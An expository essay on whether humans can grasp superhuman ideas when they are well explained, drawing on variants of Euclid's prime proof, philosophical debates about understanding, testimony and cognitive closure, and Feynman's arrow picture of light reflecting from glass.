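# Can humans grasp superhuman ideas when they are well explained, and where does comprehension give out?

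## What does it mean to grasp an idea that someone else found?

To understand something is to see why it is so and be able to use it, beyond believing that it is true. Almost everyone gets their understanding from other people. A first-year physics student understands laws of motion that took Isaac Newton years to work out, and the student's understanding counts even though someone else found them. Following an idea is usually far easier than finding it.

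How hard to find can an idea be and still be understood once someone explains it? People once asked this about the ideas of geniuses. The question now also applies to computer programs that play some games better than any champion and prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians. Here, a superhuman idea is one that no human found, or could have found unaided in a reasonable time. This definition leaves open whether people could follow the idea if it were explained well, since an idea can be hard to find without being hard to follow.

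Even in arithmetic, an answer can be much easier to check than to find. The number 30031 is the product of two primes, which are whole numbers above 1 divisible only by 1 and themselves. Someone who knows that no prime up to 13 divides it, and searches for the factors by hand, has to try 17, 19, 23 and so on until the eleventh attempt, 59, works. Someone who is told "59 times 509" can confirm it with one multiplication. But confirming the answer is only a limited way of grasping it, because the multiplication proves that the answer is right without showing how anyone would find it or what else it might be useful for.

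We can distinguish four grades of grasp. The first is repeating an idea, which takes memory and some command of the vocabulary. The second is following it, which means seeing why each step comes after the one before. The third is using it to get right answers in cases the explainer never mentioned. The fourth is rebuilding it, which means being able to reconstruct the argument from its main point without notes, and then take it further than its finder did. Two people can disagree for a long time about whether humans "understand" something when one means following and the other means rebuilding.

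### Euclid's proof at each grade

Around 300 BC Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes. The mathematician Keith Conrad calls the proof "a paragon of simplicity" in *Euclidean Proofs of Dirichlet's Theorem*. The proof is short enough to show all four grades.

If you multiply together all the primes on any finite list and add 1, you get a number N that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any prime on the list. So no prime on the list divides N. But every whole number bigger than 1 has a prime factor, so N must have a prime factor that isn't on the list. Therefore no finite list contains all the primes.

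A person who can only repeat Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes tends to say "multiply them all, add one, and you get a new prime". Conrad, in *Square Patterns and Infinitely Many Primes*, describes this as a common misunderstanding, and it is wrong. The first six primes, from 2 to 13, multiply to 30030, and adding 1 gives 30031, which is 59 times 509 and so not prime. This doesn't trouble someone who has followed the steps, because the argument needs only primes that are missing from the list, as 59 and 509 are.

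Using the proof means applying it to a question that Euclid's version doesn't answer. Every prime except 2 is odd, so it leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4. Mathematicians write the first kind as 4k+1 (5, 13, 17, 29 and so on) and the second as 4k+3 (3, 7, 11, 19 and so on). Are there infinitely many 4k+3 primes?

Suppose someone hands over a finite list of them, p₁ to pᵣ. Multiply them all, multiply by 4, and subtract 1:

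N = 4 · p₁p₂⋯pᵣ − 1

No prime on the list divides N, because each of them divides N + 1. N is one less than a multiple of 4, so it has the form 4k+3. It is also odd, so each of its prime factors has the form 4k+1 or 4k+3. The only new idea is that the product of two numbers of the form 4k+1 also has that form, since (4a+1)(4b+1) = 4(4ab+a+b) + 1. If all of N's prime factors had the form 4k+1, N would too. So at least one has the form 4k+3, and that prime is not on the list. For example, if the list is 3, 7, 11, then N is 923, which is 13 times 71. Here 13 has the form 4k+1, but 71 is 4·17 + 3 and is not on the list.

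A reader who understands the idea as well as the recipe can also say where the recipe fails. It fails for 4k+1 primes with the obvious choice of N, which is 4 times the product of the primes on the list, plus 1. If the list contains only 5, N is 21, which is 3 times 7, and neither factor is a 4k+1 prime. This happens because two 4k+3 numbers multiply to a 4k+1 number, so N can have the form 4k+1 without having a prime factor of that form. Knowing this, the reader can say what a repair needs before finding one. It needs a number that no prime on the list divides and that cannot be a product of 4k+3 primes alone.

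The repair, which Conrad gives and so does the Canadian mathematician Ram Murty (2017), in *How I discovered Euclidean proofs*, is to square first:

N = (2 · p₁p₂⋯pᵣ)² + 1

This meets the specification because no 4k+3 prime ever divides a square plus 1. For the list containing only 5, N is 101, a prime equal to 4·25 + 1. The fact about squares goes beyond Euclid's argument. One proof uses Fermat's little theorem: if a prime p does not divide n, then nᵖ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 on division by p. Suppose a 4k+3 prime p divided n² + 1. Then n² would leave remainder −1, and raising it to the power (p−1)/2, which is odd for these primes, would give −1 again. But that power of n² is nᵖ⁻¹, which must leave remainder 1 by the theorem. Many readers who could write the specification would never have thought of this.

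Murty's own early work is an example of rebuilding and extending an idea. In 1975, aged 22 and looking for a thesis topic in the library at Carleton University in Ottawa, he found an article by two mathematicians, Bateman and Low. They gave Euclid-style proofs for primes that leave a given remainder on division by 24, for every remainder that shares no factor with 24. They also seemed to suggest that such a proof exists for remainder a on division by k only if a² leaves remainder 1. Murty wrote to Bateman, who replied that he had no proof of this. Issai Schur had shown in 1912 that a Euclid-style proof exists whenever the condition holds, so Murty worked through Schur's ten pages of German with a dictionary until he could reproduce the argument in his own words. He then proved what Bateman had not, that such a proof exists only when the condition holds.

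To do that, Murty first had to define a Euclid-style proof. His definition uses polynomials, formulas such as n² + 1 whose values have only certain kinds of prime factor. An older theorem guarantees that, for any polynomial, these factors include infinitely many primes with remainder 1. The best anyone can hope for is therefore a polynomial that allows only remainders 1 and a. Murty used the Chebotarev density theorem to show that no such polynomial exists unless a² leaves remainder 1. On division by 4, both 1 and 3 meet this condition. On division by 5, 4 meets it but 2 and 3 don't. Murty, then a student, had understood Euclid's short proof well enough to prove the limits of its method. The historical survey *Euclid's theorem on the infinitude of primes* (2012) includes his result and notes that the method covers every case for 24.

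Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet proved in 1837, using much more advanced methods, that infinitely many primes leave any given remainder that shares no factor with the divisor. As far as Conrad can tell, the easy special cases were first printed only in the 1850s, more than two thousand years after Euclid. A reader today can follow the 4k+3 argument in minutes. Some of the delay is surely due to lack of interest, since even an easy result can go unfound if nobody is looking for it. Still, the delay before an idea appears is a poor guide to how long it takes to learn.

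### What philosophers ask of someone who understands

The philosopher Alison Hills explains understanding in terms of abilities. On her account, a person who understands why something is so has "cognitive control" over the link between the fact and its reason. Kenneth Boyd (2015), in *Testifying Understanding*, quotes her list of the six abilities involved. Such a person can follow someone else's explanation and restate it in their own words. They can draw the conclusion when given the reason, and give the reason when told the conclusion. They can also do these last two things in similar but not identical cases.

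The neighbouring cases matter most. A reader who is told that N is 4 times the product minus 1, and asked what follows, only has to run the argument forward. Explaining why there are infinitely many 4k+3 primes without being given N is much harder, because the reader has to come up with the 4 and the minus sign. Anyone who manages it has made a small discovery, so following an idea and finding one become harder to tell apart toward the top of the scale. Nobody needs to be able to find a superhuman idea from scratch to understand it, but on Hills's account they do need to be able to find ideas close to it.

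Hills's list omits the ability to say where an explanation stops applying, which is a gap at least for mathematics. The trick fails when 4k+3 is changed to 4k+1, even though the two cases look very similar. A person who tried "4 times the product plus 1" would be extending the explanation to a similar case, as Hills asks, and would be wrong.

Henk de Regt, a philosopher of science at Radboud University in the Netherlands, focuses on how easily people can work with a theory. *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (De Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026) restates his view that scientists understand a phenomenon when they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and does not contradict itself. A theory is intelligible to them if they can "recognize qualitatively characteristic consequences" of it without exact calculation. For example, a physicist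 who pictures a gas as a swarm of molecules can tell at once that heating a sealed container raises the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder, and needs equations only to calculate the size of the increase.

In de Regt's view, passing this test is sufficient for intelligibility but not necessary. He and his co-authors expect it to be useful mainly in the physical sciences, where theories are quantitative, and allow that other fields may need other tests. But it also works fairly well for Euclid. Someone familiar with the 4k+3 argument knows, before doing any factoring, that 923 must have a 4k+3 factor. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) adopts de Regt's criterion because researchers can apply it experimentally, judging whether scientists have understood a new idea by what they can do with it.

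On this view, a theory's intelligibility also depends on the skills and background of the people using it. De Regt and colleagues describe astrophysicists who run computer simulations of stars and then have to work out how the model's assumptions produced the result. Some do it by picturing the star as it evolves, others by a long derivation. The question of whether humans can understand an idea is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which humans and what training they have.

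An explanation can be easy to use and feel clear but still be false. A reviewer of de Regt's 2017 book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* objected in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* that just-so stories, made up after an event to fit it, seem able to meet all his conditions for understanding. This matters more when the idea comes from a source nobody can second-guess, because a comfortable but false explanation would be harder to catch.

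### Whether telling is enough

Philosophers call telling someone something "testimony", and most agree that it passes on knowledge. A visitor to Chicago who asks a stranger the way to a famous tower and gets a correct answer now knows the way. Philosophers disagree about whether testimony also passes on understanding. Federica Malfatti writes in *Can Testimony Transmit Understanding?* (2020) that the standard answer is no, and the first argument she lists for it is that understanding takes more effort from the hearer than knowledge does.

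Hills wrote in 2009 that telling is not usually a good way of acquiring understanding. Linda Zagzebski went further, arguing that a good teacher can at most recreate the conditions in which understanding arises. This position is natural if grasping an idea consists of having certain abilities. In *On Understanding and Testimony* (2019), Malfatti compares gaining understanding with learning the backstroke. A pupil at the poolside can follow and believe everything the teacher says and still be unable to swim. Duncan Pritchard gives the example of a small child whose parent explains that the house burned down because of faulty wiring. The child can repeat the reason but has no idea how wiring could start a fire.

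Boyd accepts that nobody can hand over the grasping itself. His point is that the hearer may already have what grasping takes. An experienced boxer hears that beating a left-hander is like beating a right-hander, except that she must counter the left hand instead of the right. She needs nothing more than that sentence, because she can slot the new information into a web of connections she already commands. Boyd calls this understanding that is easy for a particular person, as opposed to easy for everybody. Among his examples is the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about how the primes are spread out, which he counts as easy for a mathematics professor to understand and difficult for an undergraduate. (Understanding the statement is of course a long way from understanding a proof of it.)

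Pritchard treats understanding as a real achievement. Boyd argues that it can be one even when it comes effortlessly from being told something. He uses Pritchard's own example of Tiger Woods sinking a long putt, which is easy for Woods but still an achievement because of the years of work behind it. That seems right, but it also shows that telling can convey understanding only in limited cases. Boyd concedes that when something is difficult for the hearer, especially a whole subject such as quantum mechanics, telling may supply only the groundwork.

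Malfatti explains the difficulty in terms of beliefs rather than abilities. On her model, a person understands a fact when it fits their web of beliefs: they could have derived it, it contradicts nothing else in the web, and it connects to the rest. A person can learn a single fact on its own, but to understand it they may have to rearrange a large part of the web and discard some beliefs. She borrows a thought experiment from de Regt and Victor Gijsbers in which an angel tells Newton, in a dream, that gravity is not a force but an effect of the curvature of space-time. Newton trusts the angel completely and believes the claim, but he can do nothing with it because he lacks the mathematics to say what curved space-time would be, and because the claim contradicts most of what he has good reason to think about the world.

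Newton's dream is close to the purest possible case of a true idea, far ahead of its hearer's time, that comes from a perfect source but is badly explained. Malfatti puts much of the blame on the explanation. She argues that good explainers adjust what they say to what their hearers already believe, and make sure both sides use words in the same way. An angel who took a few years and taught a course in geometry might have done better. In a separate paper, Malfatti (2019) argues that a speaker can give others an understanding of a phenomenon that the speaker lacks, provided the speaker properly understands the theory or model that explains it.

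Euclid's proof partly supports both Boyd and Hills. A child who is told that there are infinitely many primes knows it, and an adult who is comfortable with remainders can follow the proof in a minute or two. One more sentence extends the proof: "for 4k+3, use 4 times the product, minus 1." A hearer who already commands Euclid's argument sees why this works almost at once, as Boyd describes. A hearer who can only recite the argument merely has another sentence to recite. Both heard the same words, so Hills is right that the words do not carry the ability. The 4k+1 repair is a harder case for Boyd. Someone who learns the formula with the square, and takes it on trust that no 4k+3 prime divides a square plus 1, can follow every line of the proof without understanding why a central step holds. Understanding that step takes Fermat's theorem and perhaps an afternoon of work.

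Hills says "not usually" and Boyd makes a concession about difficult cases, so the two disagree about little. The remaining question is how much of a new idea is information that a prepared person can take in, and how much depends on preparation that the person still lacks.

### Where explanation could run out

Explanation can also provide the preparation a person needs to grasp an idea. A hard idea may break into steps, each easy for someone who has understood the one before, which is roughly how a textbook works. If every superhuman idea broke into steps like that, and people could take any number of them, a good enough teacher could help people grasp any idea.

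This could fail in four ways. First, a step might require a concept that a human mind cannot form, which philosophers call cognitive closure. Second, the concepts might be within reach, but the step might have too many parts to hold in mind at once, unlike any step in Euclid's short proof. Third, the steps might all be easy but too numerous for the time available. Murty drew on three years of university mathematics, and then more, to finish his theorem about a proof that a schoolchild can follow. Fourth, some ideas may have no short explanation. Nobody can explain why 59 and 509 are the factors of 30031 much better than by doing the arithmetic. If an idea consisted of a billion facts like that one, a person with a computer could confirm it but would find nothing further to understand.

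## Are there ideas that no human mind could hold?

A dog could not learn the concept of an electron, no matter how well it was taught. In the seventeenth century, John Locke thought that people were similarly unable to understand the true nature of matter. Some philosophers now think the same about consciousness, while others think that no idea is inherently beyond human understanding.

### Deutsch's argument from computation

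David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who founded the field of quantum computation, holds one of the most optimistic views. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he rejects the worry that artificial minds might one day be as far above people as people are above insects. He argues that all thinking is computation, and that any computer whose basic operations form a universal set can carry out the computations of any other. He concludes that a human brain can think whatever an artificial mind can, apart from limits of speed and memory, which technology can overcome.

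The claim about universal sets is solid mathematics. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads one symbol at a time from a tape, looks up a rule, writes a symbol and moves along. One such machine, called universal, can imitate all the others if it has the right instructions and enough tape. Adding more complex parts makes it faster but doesn't let it compute anything new, much as someone who can only count can still add by counting repeatedly and multiply by adding repeatedly. A person can follow the same steps by hand, so a person with enough paper is universal too.

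Deutsch goes further. He calls people "universal explainers", beings that can in principle understand anything that can be understood, and he reserves the word "thinking" for processes that create explanations. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that people create explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses, and that they learn from each other in the same way. For example, someone who watches a neighbour cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling has to guess what the groove is for. On this view, a pupil always has to rebuild an idea by the same process its discoverer used, with the teacher's words as clues.

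He also argues that early humans could think, but went hundreds of thousands of years with almost no innovation because their cultures suppressed it. Anyone observing them would have seen no sign that their descendants would do quantum physics. If he is right, a long failure to understand something is poor evidence that the human brain can't understand it.

In the same essay he writes that, without running a thinking program, nobody could prove from its starting state what it will never think. That may well be true of people too, but it helps his case less than it seems to, because a limit may exist even if nobody can prove it in advance.

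### Minsky's aliens

In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, argues that people could converse with aliens who wanted to cooperate, because every mind has limited space, time and materials. A scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion subsets of features, so a creature that took in each scene as an indivisible whole would never meet the same one twice and could not learn from experience. He concludes that aliens must divide the world into objects and look for causes, as people do.

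Minsky also argues that the simplest useful ideas have no close variants. With his student Daniel Bobrow, he listed Turing machines and looked at what the first few thousand did. Most stopped, erased their input or got stuck in loops. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols one longer. A mind that searches among simple processes will therefore find the same arithmetic that humans have. Arithmetic is so rigid that removing the number 4 only changes the names of the numbers. If 2 plus 2 is now 5, then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9.

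He calls his own arguments "very weak", and they are narrower than Deutsch's. He allows that communication may be impossible with aliens who have evolved far beyond us, and that his argument about simple ideas must fail at some point for complicated ones, which can vary in all kinds of ways. A superhuman idea is more likely to be complicated than simple. His point about parts still applies, though. A mind with limited resources has to build its ideas from parts it can handle separately, and a teacher can explain those parts one at a time. But another mind's parts might be much bigger than ours.

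### Davidson on languages that nobody could translate

The American philosopher Donald Davidson doubted that anyone could make sense of a wholly alien way of thinking. A conceptual scheme is a system of categories for organising experience, and if two schemes differed enough, an idea stated in one would have no counterpart in the other. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) identifies schemes with languages, so an alien scheme would be a language that is "largely true but not translatable". He argues that we have no idea what this would mean. He draws on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to state the condition under which each of its sentences is true. For example, the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. Here "snow is white" translates the German, and without a translation we could not say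 what it is for the sentence to be true.

Davidson questions whether a go-between could show us that a language exists which we cannot translate. Suppose we can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating anything, and whether we had understood Saturnian correctly. He also considers languages that we can translate only in part. An interpreter has to assume that the speakers are right about most things, or the work cannot begin. If the interpreter still cannot translate some of what they say, evidence cannot settle whether the speakers have different concepts or only different beliefs.

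This gives optimists only limited support. Davidson warns that it would be equally wrong to announce that all speakers share one scheme. His argument is about what we could have grounds to say about another mind, and a mind could be beyond us even if we had no grounds to say so. Translation also only enables a hearer to repeat an idea. Most English speakers can repeat a hard theorem stated in English but can't follow it.

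### The case for built-in limits

The philosopher Colin McGinn introduced the term "cognitive closure" for the dog's predicament. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he starts from the fact that minds, like bodies, are products of biology, and sees no reason why one species should have a mind suited to every truth. He imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives, as David Hume thought people do. Such a mind could never form the idea of an atom. It might notice that iron rusts and never understand why, although there is nothing mysterious about iron.

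McGinn thinks people are in this position toward consciousness. Some natural property of the brain must explain how it produces experience, but looking inward reveals only the experience and not its link to the brain, and he doubts that studying the brain from outside can reveal the link either. He also argues that a complete theory would explain how a bat's brain produces whatever the bat experiences when it navigates by echoes. To understand that theory, people would need to grasp what the experience is like, and he takes it that they cannot.

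*Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) summarises McGinn's later suggestion about why consciousness baffles people. People understand things by breaking them into elements that combine according to laws, and McGinn thinks consciousness does not break up in this way. If Minsky is right that every mind with limited resources has to work with parts, aliens would be as baffled by consciousness as people are. The limit would be real but not specific to humans, and no other mind with limited resources could explain consciousness to us.

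The linguist Noam Chomsky separates problems, which human minds can in principle solve, from mysteries, which they cannot. His *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (2014) treats the existence of mysteries as a truism of biology. The genes that let an embryo grow arms also prevent it from growing wings, and an organism with no constraints on its growth would be a shapeless blob. In the same way, whatever gives the mind its abilities should also limit them. Rats never learn to run a maze based on the prime numbers because they lack the concept. Chomsky replies to Deutsch that the search for better explanations may be infinite and still have limits, just as English has infinitely many sentences, none of them Greek.

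He is right about infinity, but universal computers are an awkward case for his argument. They do have limits, since Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. But this limit applies to all computers alike, so it would not place people below some better computer. The comparison with arms and wings assumes that minds are specialised as limbs are, which Deutsch denies.

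Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of psychology, called such limits "epistemic boundedness", meaning significant constraints on the beliefs a mind can entertain. The relevant part of his argument concerns concepts.

 

According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Fodor held that people cannot learn new concepts, because every concept they can ever express is in the brain at birth. In *The Brain and its Boundaries*, Dennett (1991) mocks the implication that Aristotle had the concept of an airplane but never used it. If Fodor were right, people could never acquire a concept they were not born with.

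People do seem to borrow concepts from experts, however. A patient can talk correctly about her haemoglobin level while knowing only that doctors measure it. Borrowing overcomes the limit of a fixed stock of concepts, but often it only lets the borrower repeat what the experts say.

Fodor (1983) makes a better point in *Modularity of Mind*, where he argues against a theory of learning. He accepts that a few basic operations are enough to build computational processes of any complexity, but denies it follows that a learning mechanism could build them from experience. Deutsch's argument has the same gap as that theory. Even if a brain could in principle run the program for an idea, it doesn't follow that any course of teaching would install it.

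Missing concepts are only one possible source of limits. *Epistemic boundedness* (1993) adds others, including limits on how a mind is implemented and limits on abduction, the step of coming up with a hypothesis. If abduction were the only limit, there would be ideas that people never find but could follow once someone told them.

### Chimpanzees and nine-year-olds

Nobody can explain an electron to a chimpanzee. If some mind is as far beyond ours as ours is beyond a chimpanzee's, we can't understand its best ideas, however patiently it explains them. McGinn makes the same comparison using monkeys.

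Dennett finds it unimpressive. A monkey isn't baffled by a question about electrons, because it cannot understand the question any more than the answer, whereas people do understand the questions that baffle them. People also have language, and they have pencil and paper, without which he doubts a human brain could grasp even long division. He does not deny that some things may be forever beyond human understanding, but he criticizes McGinn for declaring consciousness one of them without looking at what cognitive science had to offer.

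Dennett also turns a doctrine of Chomsky and Fodor against them. Both have praised the human ability to parse an infinity of sentences. If people can understand all the sentences of their language, Dennett asks, why not the ones that state the solution to the problem of consciousness? But language does not guarantee that its users will understand every sentence, though it lets them rewrite the difficult ones. "The rat that the cat that the dog chased bit died" is grammatical, but few readers get through it at the first attempt, and two more animals would defeat almost everyone. Anyone can follow "The dog chased the cat, the cat bit the rat, and the rat died."

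Deutsch sees a sharp line between humans and other apes. He writes that no other living ape can imitate new and complex behaviour, because doing so requires guessing what the behaviour is for. Minsky points to a related ability. People can treat a whole description as a single part of another description, which lets them think about the products of their own thinking. If crossing such a line makes a mind universal, then chimpanzees' inability to grasp our ideas is a misleading guide to our own limits, because a better mind would have no further line to cross. But crossing one line does not show that there are no others, and we could be unaware of a further one, just as chimpanzees are presumably unaware of the one that separates them from us.

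Thomas Nagel's comparison is harder to dismiss, because the people in it have language. *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward, 2009) sets out the argument from Nagel's 1986 book *The View from Nowhere*. People with a permanent mental age of nine cannot conceive some things that others can. There could be beings as far above Nagel as he is above those people, and they might conceive things that he cannot. A community of permanent nine-year-olds could adopt Davidson's argument and wrongly conclude that their language could express every truth.

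Nagel regards the opposing view, that whatever exists must be conceivable by us, as a form of idealism, the doctrine that the world depends on minds. Edward disagrees in *Has Nagel uncovered a form of idealism?*, arguing that someone can believe that mountains would outlast every mind and still believe that the world contains only the sorts of things people could conceive.

Edward also objects that Nagel explains why limits seem plausible without answering the reasons others have given against them. In Edward's own example, a child who knows the rules of chess sees a player resign and asks why. The players explain, demonstrating on the board, that the opponent could force checkmate in four moves. The child understands the general idea but cannot follow how it works in this position, and tests suggest that he never will, except in simple positions. Yet he lacks no concept, because the explanation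 involves only kings, moves and other things he knows.

So even if our language could express every truth, we might be unable to follow some of them. Dennett challenged McGinn to give an example of a creature that understands a question but could never understand the answer. The child fits that description, but Dennett wanted a real example, and this child is imaginary.

### What pencil and paper add

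With enough paper and time, anyone who can follow simple rules could carry out the steps of a champion-beating chess program by hand. They would win their games but learn almost nothing about why they won. The work would also be very slow, since a billion steps at one per second take nearly 32 years.

Deutsch himself distinguishes following rules from understanding. In an interview with the Dutch research organisation TNO, *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), he says that a human chess champion can write a book about how he won, but a chess program cannot, because it only followed rules. A person who carries out the program by hand cannot write that book either, for the same reason.

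Deutsch could reply that some programs do understand, and that a person could carry out one of those. But any understanding would then seem to belong to the mind being simulated, not to the person working through the steps. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point by imagining a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Turing's result supports the claim that people can compute whatever another mind computes. Deutsch needs other support for the claim that they could also understand it, and he has Popper's account of learning and people's record of understanding things so far.

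Deutsch makes an exception for memory, and the exception may be large. A finite brain can hold only finitely many different thoughts, but there are infinitely many whole numbers, so some are too long for anyone to hold in mind digit by digit. This limit matters little for numbers, but it would matter more if some idea worth having were that long and had no shorter form.

In the forced checkmate described earlier, if the losing side has 30 legal replies at each of its three turns, a complete proof has 27,000 lines. A strong player does not read them all, because she sees that most of the replies don't stop the threat. A notebook containing every line would let the child verify the checkmate without understanding why it works. He could still hold only a few lines at a time in working memory, the small store for what a person is thinking about at one moment. If that is why he can't understand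 the checkmate, a limit on how much he can hold in mind has become a limit on the kind of idea he can grasp. Fodor similarly wrote in *Too hard for our kind of mind*, his London Review of Books review of McGinn's book, that people are either not smart enough for the problem of consciousness or "smart in the wrong way", and that the two may amount to the same thing.

Deutsch would use technology to give the child more memory and speed. On Edward's reading, Nagel would answer that a person whose faculties improved that dramatically would no longer be one of "us". Deutsch and Nagel could agree on what such a person might understand but disagree on whether a human had understood it. Someone who uses a notebook is clearly still human, but someone with an enlarged brain might not be.

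### True theories that never feel right

McGinn's opponents also accuse him of confusing two kinds of failure. For Vlerick and Boudry, people are representationally closed to something if they could never, even in principle, produce the true theory of it. They are psychologically closed to a theory if they could never grasp it intuitively, even with the theory in front of them. Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the sun goes round the earth, is easy to grasp but false. Quantum mechanics may be true but impossible to grasp intuitively. Perhaps nobody will ever find it intuitive that a particle can be in two places at once, yet physicists use Schrödinger's equation to describe how such particles behave.

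Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn's evidence is all about intuition. The link between brain and mind strikes him as eerie, and thinking about it makes his head spin. Neither reaction would stop scientists from finding the correct theory and using it. Vlerick and Boudry add that they have refuted only his argument, and that there may still be things human minds cannot grasp.

Galileo and his contemporaries counted a theory as intelligible only if a craftsman could in principle build a machine that worked as the theory described. Isaac Newton's theory of gravity failed this test because it had bodies pulling on each other across empty space, which Newton himself thought absurd. Physicists accepted the theory anyway and abandoned the test. Chomsky regards this as a retreat, in which scientists stopped trying to make the world intelligible and settled for intelligible theories. Vlerick and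 Boudry don't regret the change. They quote the philosopher Robert McCauley, who observes that the ideas that the earth moves and that microbes can kill once offended common sense as much as quantum mechanics does now.

We seem to have lost little understanding in the retreat. Students apply Newton's theory of gravity to new cases, and Einstein went beyond it. Physicists have no picture of quantum mechanics made of everyday objects, but they do have some intuitions about it. They know without calculating that confining an electron to a smaller space raises its lowest possible energy, which is the kind of foresight that de Regt looks for in people who find a theory intelligible.

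Edward's child has a different problem. There is too much of the explanation for him to follow, although it is correct, uses familiar words and offends no intuition. A scientific theory could also be too large for any human to understand. It could give good predictions when a computer runs it, while humans could do no more than repeat its conclusions. Vlerick and Boudry require a coherent web of representations for understanding, so they would presumably not count having the theory written down as understanding it. But their distinction concerns truth and intuition, and does not address the problem of size.

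### What would count as evidence

Nobody can give an example of an idea that no human could hold, because anyone who could explain the idea would already hold it. Optimists can't prove that humans could hold every idea by listing the ones people have understood, because the list can't include ideas that nobody has had.

McGinn tries to avoid this problem by pointing to a question instead of an idea. He admits that a long failure to answer it is "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive". It is weak evidence that we couldn't understand the answer if it were explained, because it shows only that the answer is hard to find. Chomsky imagines a differently structured intelligence that finds our mysteries simple and wonders why we cannot solve them. The informative test would be for that intelligence to explain one of them to us. If generations of able students with good teachers could only repeat the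 answer, that would be real evidence of closure, though a better explanation might still turn up.

Until something like that happens, the pessimists have good reason to think that the unaided human mind has limits, but no good reason to think that any particular theory lies beyond them. Experiences may be an exception. Perhaps no lecture could convey what echolocation is like for a bat, although Dennett objects that McGinn assumes this without arguing for it. The optimists can fairly say that people with enough paper and time could carry out any computation. But they have not shown that people would understand what they had computed, and the chess example suggests that size alone could prevent it.

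## Can a person of ordinary ability understand advanced physics from explanation?

Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light interacts with electrons, is one of the most accurate theories in science. Physics students usually don't study it until graduate school. Richard Feynman, an American physicist who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on it, explained it to the public in four lectures, which he published in 1985 as *QED*. He told his audience that nobody, including his own students, understands why nature behaves as the theory describes. But he thought he could show them how it behaves, using almost no mathematics.

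### Feynman's arrows

If you shine light of one colour straight at a thick block of glass, about 4% of it bounces back from the front surface. A thin sheet also has a back surface close behind the front one, and the amount it reflects depends on its thickness. As the sheet gets thicker, the reflection climbs from zero, where the back surface cancels the reflection from the front, to 16%, then falls back to zero and starts again. Simply adding the reflections from the two surfaces would give about 8% at every thickness.

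Light comes in particles called photons, and physicists can calculate only the probability that a photon will arrive at a given place. Feynman's method is to draw an arrow for each way the photon could get there, join the arrows head to tail, and draw a final arrow from the start of the first to the end of the last. The square of the final arrow's length is the probability.

For a single surface the arrow has length 0.2, because 0.2 squared is 0.04, or 4%. A sheet gives two arrows of about that length, one for each surface. Their directions come from an imaginary stopwatch with one very fast hand, which runs from when the photon leaves the lamp until it reaches the detector. Each arrow points where the hand stopped, except that the arrow for the front surface is reversed.

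In an extremely thin sheet, the two trips take almost exactly the same time, so the reversal makes the arrows point in opposite directions and they cancel. In a thicker sheet, the trip to the back surface takes longer, so its arrow turns further. After an extra half turn the arrows line up, their total length is 0.4, and the probability is 0.16. After a full extra turn they cancel again. When they are at right angles, Pythagoras's theorem gives a probability of 0.04 + 0.04, or 0.08.

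A reader who has followed this can make predictions. If a sheet of glass first reflects the most red light at a thickness of 110 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), it will reflect almost none at 220 and the most again at 330. The hand turns faster for blue light, so blue reaches its first peak in a thinner sheet. A film of uneven thickness should therefore show different colours in different places, as soap bubbles and oil on a wet road do.

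Taylor (2000), in *Exercises for the “REFLECT” Software Program*, wrote problems about the arrows for students to solve with a program that draws them. One problem corrects a simplification by accounting for how light that reflects from the back surface passes through the front surface on the way in and on the way out. Each passage shrinks the arrow to 0.98 of its length, so the second arrow is 0.98 × 0.2 × 0.98, or about 0.192, and the reflection peaks at 15.4% instead of 16%.

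Another problem exposes a fault in the program. If a surface reflects with an arrow of length 0.5, the arrow for passing through it must be √(1 − 0.25), or 0.866, so that the two probabilities add up to 1. But the program counts only two routes to each detector. At the thickness that reflects the most, it gives 76.6% for reflection and 31.6% for transmission, a total of 108.2%. Taylor reports that some students noticed the wrong totals and worked out that the program leaves out longer routes, in which light bounces back and forth inside the glass several times. When the surfaces reflect strongly, the arrows for these routes are too big to ignore. The students had found where a version of the idea fails and what would repair it, which goes beyond applying the idea to new cases.

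Other parts of the theory stay out of reach. The length 0.2 depends on the kind of glass. For light that arrives head-on, the length is (n − 1)/(n + 1), where n is how many times slower light travels in the material than in empty space. Ordinary glass has an n of 1.5, which gives 0.2. Diamond has an n of about 2.4, which gives 0.41, so one surface of a diamond reflects about 17% of the light. Anyone can use this formula, but deriving it takes the wave theory of light and some calculus. Readers who can't derive it have to take it on trust, like those who accept without proof that no 4k+3 prime divides a square plus 1.

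Even the idea that light reflects from the glass's two surfaces is a simplification. Later in the book, Feynman explains that electrons throughout the glass scatter the light, and he calls the front and back arrows "mathematical constructions that give us the right answer". The book also describes the theory's most famous success, its prediction of the strength of the electron's magnetism. An early version of quantum theory gave 1 in suitable units, and Julian Schwinger later calculated about 1.00116, close to the measured value. A reader can learn that the extra 0.00116 comes from additional ways for the electron to interact with light, each with its own arrow, but cannot calculate it and so can only repeat what the book says.

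In a passage quoted in the blog post *Feynman On What "Science" Is* (2014), Feynman answers the complaint that he is leaving out the real work with a comparison to Maya priests, who predicted the risings of Venus using difficult rules for arithmetic. A priest could explain subtraction to someone who had never been to school by telling them to count 584 beans into a pot, take out 236 and count the rest. Counting beans is easy to understand but slower than using the priests' rules, which take years to learn. Similarly, Styer says in *Richard Feynman's Book QED* that *QED* teaches students what is going on behind the calculations, not how to do them.

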